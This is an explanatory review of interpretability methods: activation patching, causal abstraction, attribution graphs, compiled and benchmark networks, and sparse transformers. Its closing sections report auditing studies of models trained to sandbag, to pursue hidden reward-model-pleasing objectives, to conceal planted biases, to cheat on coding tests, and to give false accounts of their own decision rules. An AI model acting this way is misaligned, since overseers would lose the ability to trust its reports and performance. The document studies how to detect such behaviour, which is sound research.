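In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to look for where a language model stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the representation of the name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activity one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought the answer back. They then successfully gave the model new facts by editing weights in that part of the model.

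Editing the layers identified by patching worked, which seemed to confirm that patching had found the right location. But Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing other layers could work just as well, and that the patching results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

Both findings can be right, because patching shows where information passes, while an edit can add new information elsewhere that overrides it. Similarly, someone may correctly identify the pipe that heats a room and still warm the room with an electric heater in another corner. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact was stored.

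The location of an edit may matter more under stricter tests. In 2024, Guo and colleagues worked out the mechanism of factual recall to identify which components look up a fact. Edits to these components held up better when the format of the question changed, and further training was less likely to undo them.

### Several explanations that pass

An explanation can pass every test a researcher has tried and still have rivals that pass too. Suppose a network calculates XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, by two parallel routes:

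Route A: (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

Route B: (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Suppose a network has two routes, A and B, and either is enough to produce the output. A researcher who keeps only one of them will find a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, but the circuit's intermediate steps will differ depending on which route was kept. Ablating the proposed circuit reveals the problem, because the network still gives the right answer. Real networks can contain such duplicates. Zhong and colleagues found that some of their networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

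In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the swap tests of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

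They argue that, despite their result, a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If two explanations correctly predict every intervention that matters for some purpose, an engineer can use either. But if they predict different results for an intervention nobody has tried, a researcher should try it. The complexity results described earlier explain why nobody can test every combination of parts in a large network this way.

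Another weakness of causal abstraction comes from the alignment map, a function that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. Researchers use one because a variable, such as S in the three-number example, may be spread over many units. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

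If every input produces different activity, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activity, compute S and write the result back in a form that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a flexible probe can memorise labels.

Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues object that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and that without it there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Random networks are a practical control, as they are for probes. A match is convincing only if the same kind of map fails on a network that cannot do the task. Nanda and colleagues relied less on such maps because they could find the waves in the weights.

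### Attribution graphs in language models

Large language models have too many parts for researchers to work through each circuit by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a more readable substitute for the model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder uses features to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so the features can replace the layer's calculation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

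For a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The effect of one active feature on another is then simply

contribution = activation × weight

If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the next feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. The graph is a causal map for one prompt, and its labels come mostly from the passages that activate each feature. It treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, though later versions have begun to explain this.

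A graph describes the substitute model, so researchers have to check its findings against the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model works out Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas, and also uses a more direct route to Austin.

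When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The result of this patching experiment would be hard to predict correctly by accident, because replacing features that merely helped the model write fluently would not have changed the answer to California's capital.

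The same method gave a partial account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Ameisen and colleagues describe the model using parallel routes, whereas the 6502 adds column by column and carries. One route determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Others estimate the size of the total, at about 92 in one case, and combining the results gives 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the total, but it did not fully predict the model's answers when digits were altered.

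### How much the circuits explain

The best results account for nearly all of a narrow behaviour, but much less of what a large model does in general. Arora and colleagues studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They found a circuit of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with more than 450,000 neurons at each position in a text. The sentences followed four simple templates, and the circuit covers only neurons, with attention left in place.

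Results for ordinary text are weaker. Ameisen and colleagues used 10 million features to replace all the neurons of a small 18-layer model. The replacement predicted the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original for about half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. In one representative attribution graph, paths consisting only of readable features carried 61 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output, and the rest depended on corrections that nobody can interpret.

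The graphs also helped predict the effects of interventions, within limits. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the substitute and original models in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

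Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, the findings they highlight capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter reflects their own judgement of how often they gained insight, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain.

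Newer transcoders have improved these scores only modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. With the same number of active features, the share of influence carried entirely by readable paths was 0.04 higher in the best design than in the Per-Layer TopK design. The gain was 0.008 on a more lenient score that gives partial credit for each step.

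## Testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists try their methods on a processor before trusting them on a brain. Interpretability researchers can go further by building a network that uses a mechanism they chose in advance, then checking whether a method identifies it.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 for every x and 0 for every other letter, then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one.

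| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first step uses only one letter at a time, so the compiler turns it into a layer of neurons. In simplified form, the input for x connects to is_x with a weight of 1, and the inputs for other letters connect to it with a weight of 0. The average uses information from other positions, so it becomes an attention layer that takes an equal share from each. At the third position every share is 1/3, and the layer calculates ⅓(1 + 0 + 0). A transformer alternates between attention layers and layers of neurons, starting with attention, so the finished network also has two layers that do nothing.

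A researcher can now run a method on the network and grade the circuit it recovers. The input, the four layers and the output make six components with 15 possible forward links, of which the program uses four. The input supplies letters to the neurons and positions to the second attention layer, the neurons supply is_x to that attention layer, and that layer supplies the output. A method might score three of these links above all 11 false ones but score the link that carries positions below five of the false ones. The true link would then score higher in 33 + 6 = 39 of the 4 × 11 = 44 pairs of a true and a false link, giving an AUROC of 39/44, or about 0.89.

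Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with most weights and activations at 0 and each variable in its own place in the activity. A tuning curve for the variable is_x would be perfect, and the obvious conclusion from it would be right, but we would learn little from this about how well tuning curves work in networks that learned their weights.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

To make the test more realistic, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new networks to carry out known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the new network and swapped activations between inputs during training. The network's output had to match the program's output after the same swap if the swap was in an assigned part, and stay the same if it was anywhere else.

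The second rule is needed because a network can pass every test of the assigned part while containing other active parts that the supposed ground truth leaves out. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2 and the assigned part does this correctly, while two other parts add x and subtract x. The network passes the tests because these two parts cancel, but swapping just one of them changes the output.

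The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which links belong to the circuit, clearly beat a method that learns which components it can mask, but its lead over a method based on integrated gradients was not significant. Earlier researchers had found no significant difference between ACDC and the masking method on a few tasks, relying mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand.

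The training may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. This could explain why two other gradient methods did badly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which extends the collection, says there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

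### Correlation and intervention in one comparison

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods on four ordinary language models and one network with a known circuit. In one task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

For the ordinary models, the researchers scored circuits by behaviour. Each method ranked all the links. The researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent, then progressively more, and replaced the activity on the remaining links with activity from a contrasting input. They measured the circuit's faithfulness at each size. The score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, the value for the whole model, so 0 is best. If faithfulness rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 as links were added, the score would be 0.5.

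One of the methods, information flow routes, is correlational. It includes a link if one component's output closely resembles another's input. Exact patching swaps the activity on each link in turn, which takes too long in large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps at once:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) × gradient

Suppose the output is a² and a swap changes a from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the output actually rises by 8. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Here the average is 4, so the estimate becomes 4 × 2 = 8.

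| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

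The correlational method did almost as well as attribution patching on the known circuit. But those scores come from a single network, where random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between them mean little. In the ordinary models the gap was large, and on one task the correlational method did worse than a random ranking. The test somewhat favours interventional methods because it replaces activity as they do. Still, resemblance between activations is an unreliable guide to which links a model can do without.

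Exact patching had the worst score on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples. Exact patching also tests each link separately, so it has the same weakness as Jonas and Kording's lesions of single transistors.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carry in two-digit addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, swapping activity along directions trained to match the proposed algorithm gave the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time, averaged over layers. The figure was 47 per cent for selected neurons, 38 for selected autoencoder features and 35 for the entire activity at that point. In Gemma 2, no method did better than chance. Mueller and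 colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, which would fit the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by parallel routes.

The trained directions also did better on other tasks, as expected, because only they were fitted to the proposed variable. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, and the features were generally no better. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders more directly, on artificial activity made from known features. One type of autoencoder reproduced the activity better by exploiting noise, without learning the true features.

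*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods and improved the best result on a multiple-choice task in Qwen 2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04. Another discarded links whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. This method scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 it did worse than plain attribution patching, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. None of the new entries has a score on the network with the known circuit, so the competition measured progress at preserving behaviour but did not show whether the circuits were correct.

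### Changing the network instead of the method

Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to 0, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. For 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that performed well were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall error.

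One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 words or symbols might give an average of 0.2, but among 40 they would give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence of mechanistic understanding, because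 the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure that nobody had built in or looked for before.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely to match the most capable models. They had not found a way to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose to study circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. To learn about an ordinary network this way, researchers have to connect it to a sparse one that imitates its calculations, and the results are still preliminary.

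### Finding a planted secret

Safety researchers mostly want to know whether a large model has a hidden goal or habit, which they can learn without knowing its full circuit. They test their methods by planting one in a model and asking someone else to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective: to please the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But other auditing techniques were also available, so the teams' success doesn't show how much the autoencoders added.

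Investigators did badly in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The investigators had 160 person-hours to question the models and probe their activations, but they classified only one model correctly. They identified one underperformer, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three normal models. Labeling all five models as normal would have been right for three of them.

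The probes did better than questioning, but the opposing team had trained some models to have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and these caused false alarms. In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so it was better at correcting underperformance than at detecting it.

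Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained each version not to acknowledge its behaviour. The agent made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many plain-text openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

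Tools that look inside the model helped only with easier targets. On the easiest group, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with autoencoder features, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two of the best prompting tools.

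Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder correctly found features related to programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A better investigator might learn more with the same tools.

### When questioning gives the wrong answer

Questioning a model is unreliable if the model misdescribes itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models had learned to explain their real rule, some had learned a false explanation, and some had learned none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

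| Information for the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth. Otherwise, relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision, gave the best results of the methods shown. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing hardly helped.

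Zhong and colleagues also found that whether the rule used a piece of information explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but at most about 2 per cent for autoencoder features and the logit lens, which translates internal activity into words. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended simply on which piece of information was being scored. The agent needed to know which information the model used, but the latter two tools showed which information was available to the model.

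### The same secret, planted differently

Training a model briefly on one narrow subject can leave traces in its activity that ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained this way with their originals. The differences in activity revealed the subject even on unrelated text, and an agent that used them identified it much better than one that could only ask the models questions. According to the study, these signals are artificially strong.

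Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how often the quirk is found. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models within each family showed the quirk about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time, but 16.3 per cent of the time for models that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model's answers.

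The usual remedy is to mix unrelated material into the training data. In eight comparisons, this made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. A tool's score on a model with a planted quirk therefore depends partly on how the model was made, and a benchmark that uses one training recipe can rank tools differently from a benchmark that uses another.

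*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with a planted bias stated that bias and how well an auditor found it by questioning them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

### What a failed test proves

Critics of the chip experiment said that the methods' failure proved little because a processor is unlike a brain. Compiled networks are open to a similar objection, because a compiler assigned each variable its place and they lack whatever structure learning would have produced. Planted models did learn, but often from brief training on a single subject. The main complaint about them is that their secrets are too easy to find for a method's success to prove much.

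A tool may pass such a test by detecting only the traces of narrow training, and then fail on a real model. A gradient method could also fail on the InterpBench networks because their gradients are unusually small, and still work on an ordinary network.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot recover accurate circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues also treat failure in a simple setting as a warning about harder ones. This is a reasonable presumption, but it holds only if the test is easier in every respect that matters to the method. Small size and a single task make a network easier to analyse, but small gradients may not. Taylor and colleagues also note that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than models that came to underperform by accident.

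A single failure proves that a method's output can look convincing and still be wrong. Granger causality failed this way when it produced a false arrow in the decoder, and that holds whatever the differences between chips and brains. Anyone who trusts the same kind of output from a brain or a language model needs a further reason to think it is right in that case.

When a network's workings are known, researchers can also find out why a method failed, which helps them judge whether it will fail on other networks. A method that reports what information is present instead of what the network uses will probably mislead in any network that carries unused information. If the method failed because of gradients that only one training procedure produces, the next step is to repeat the test on networks trained differently.
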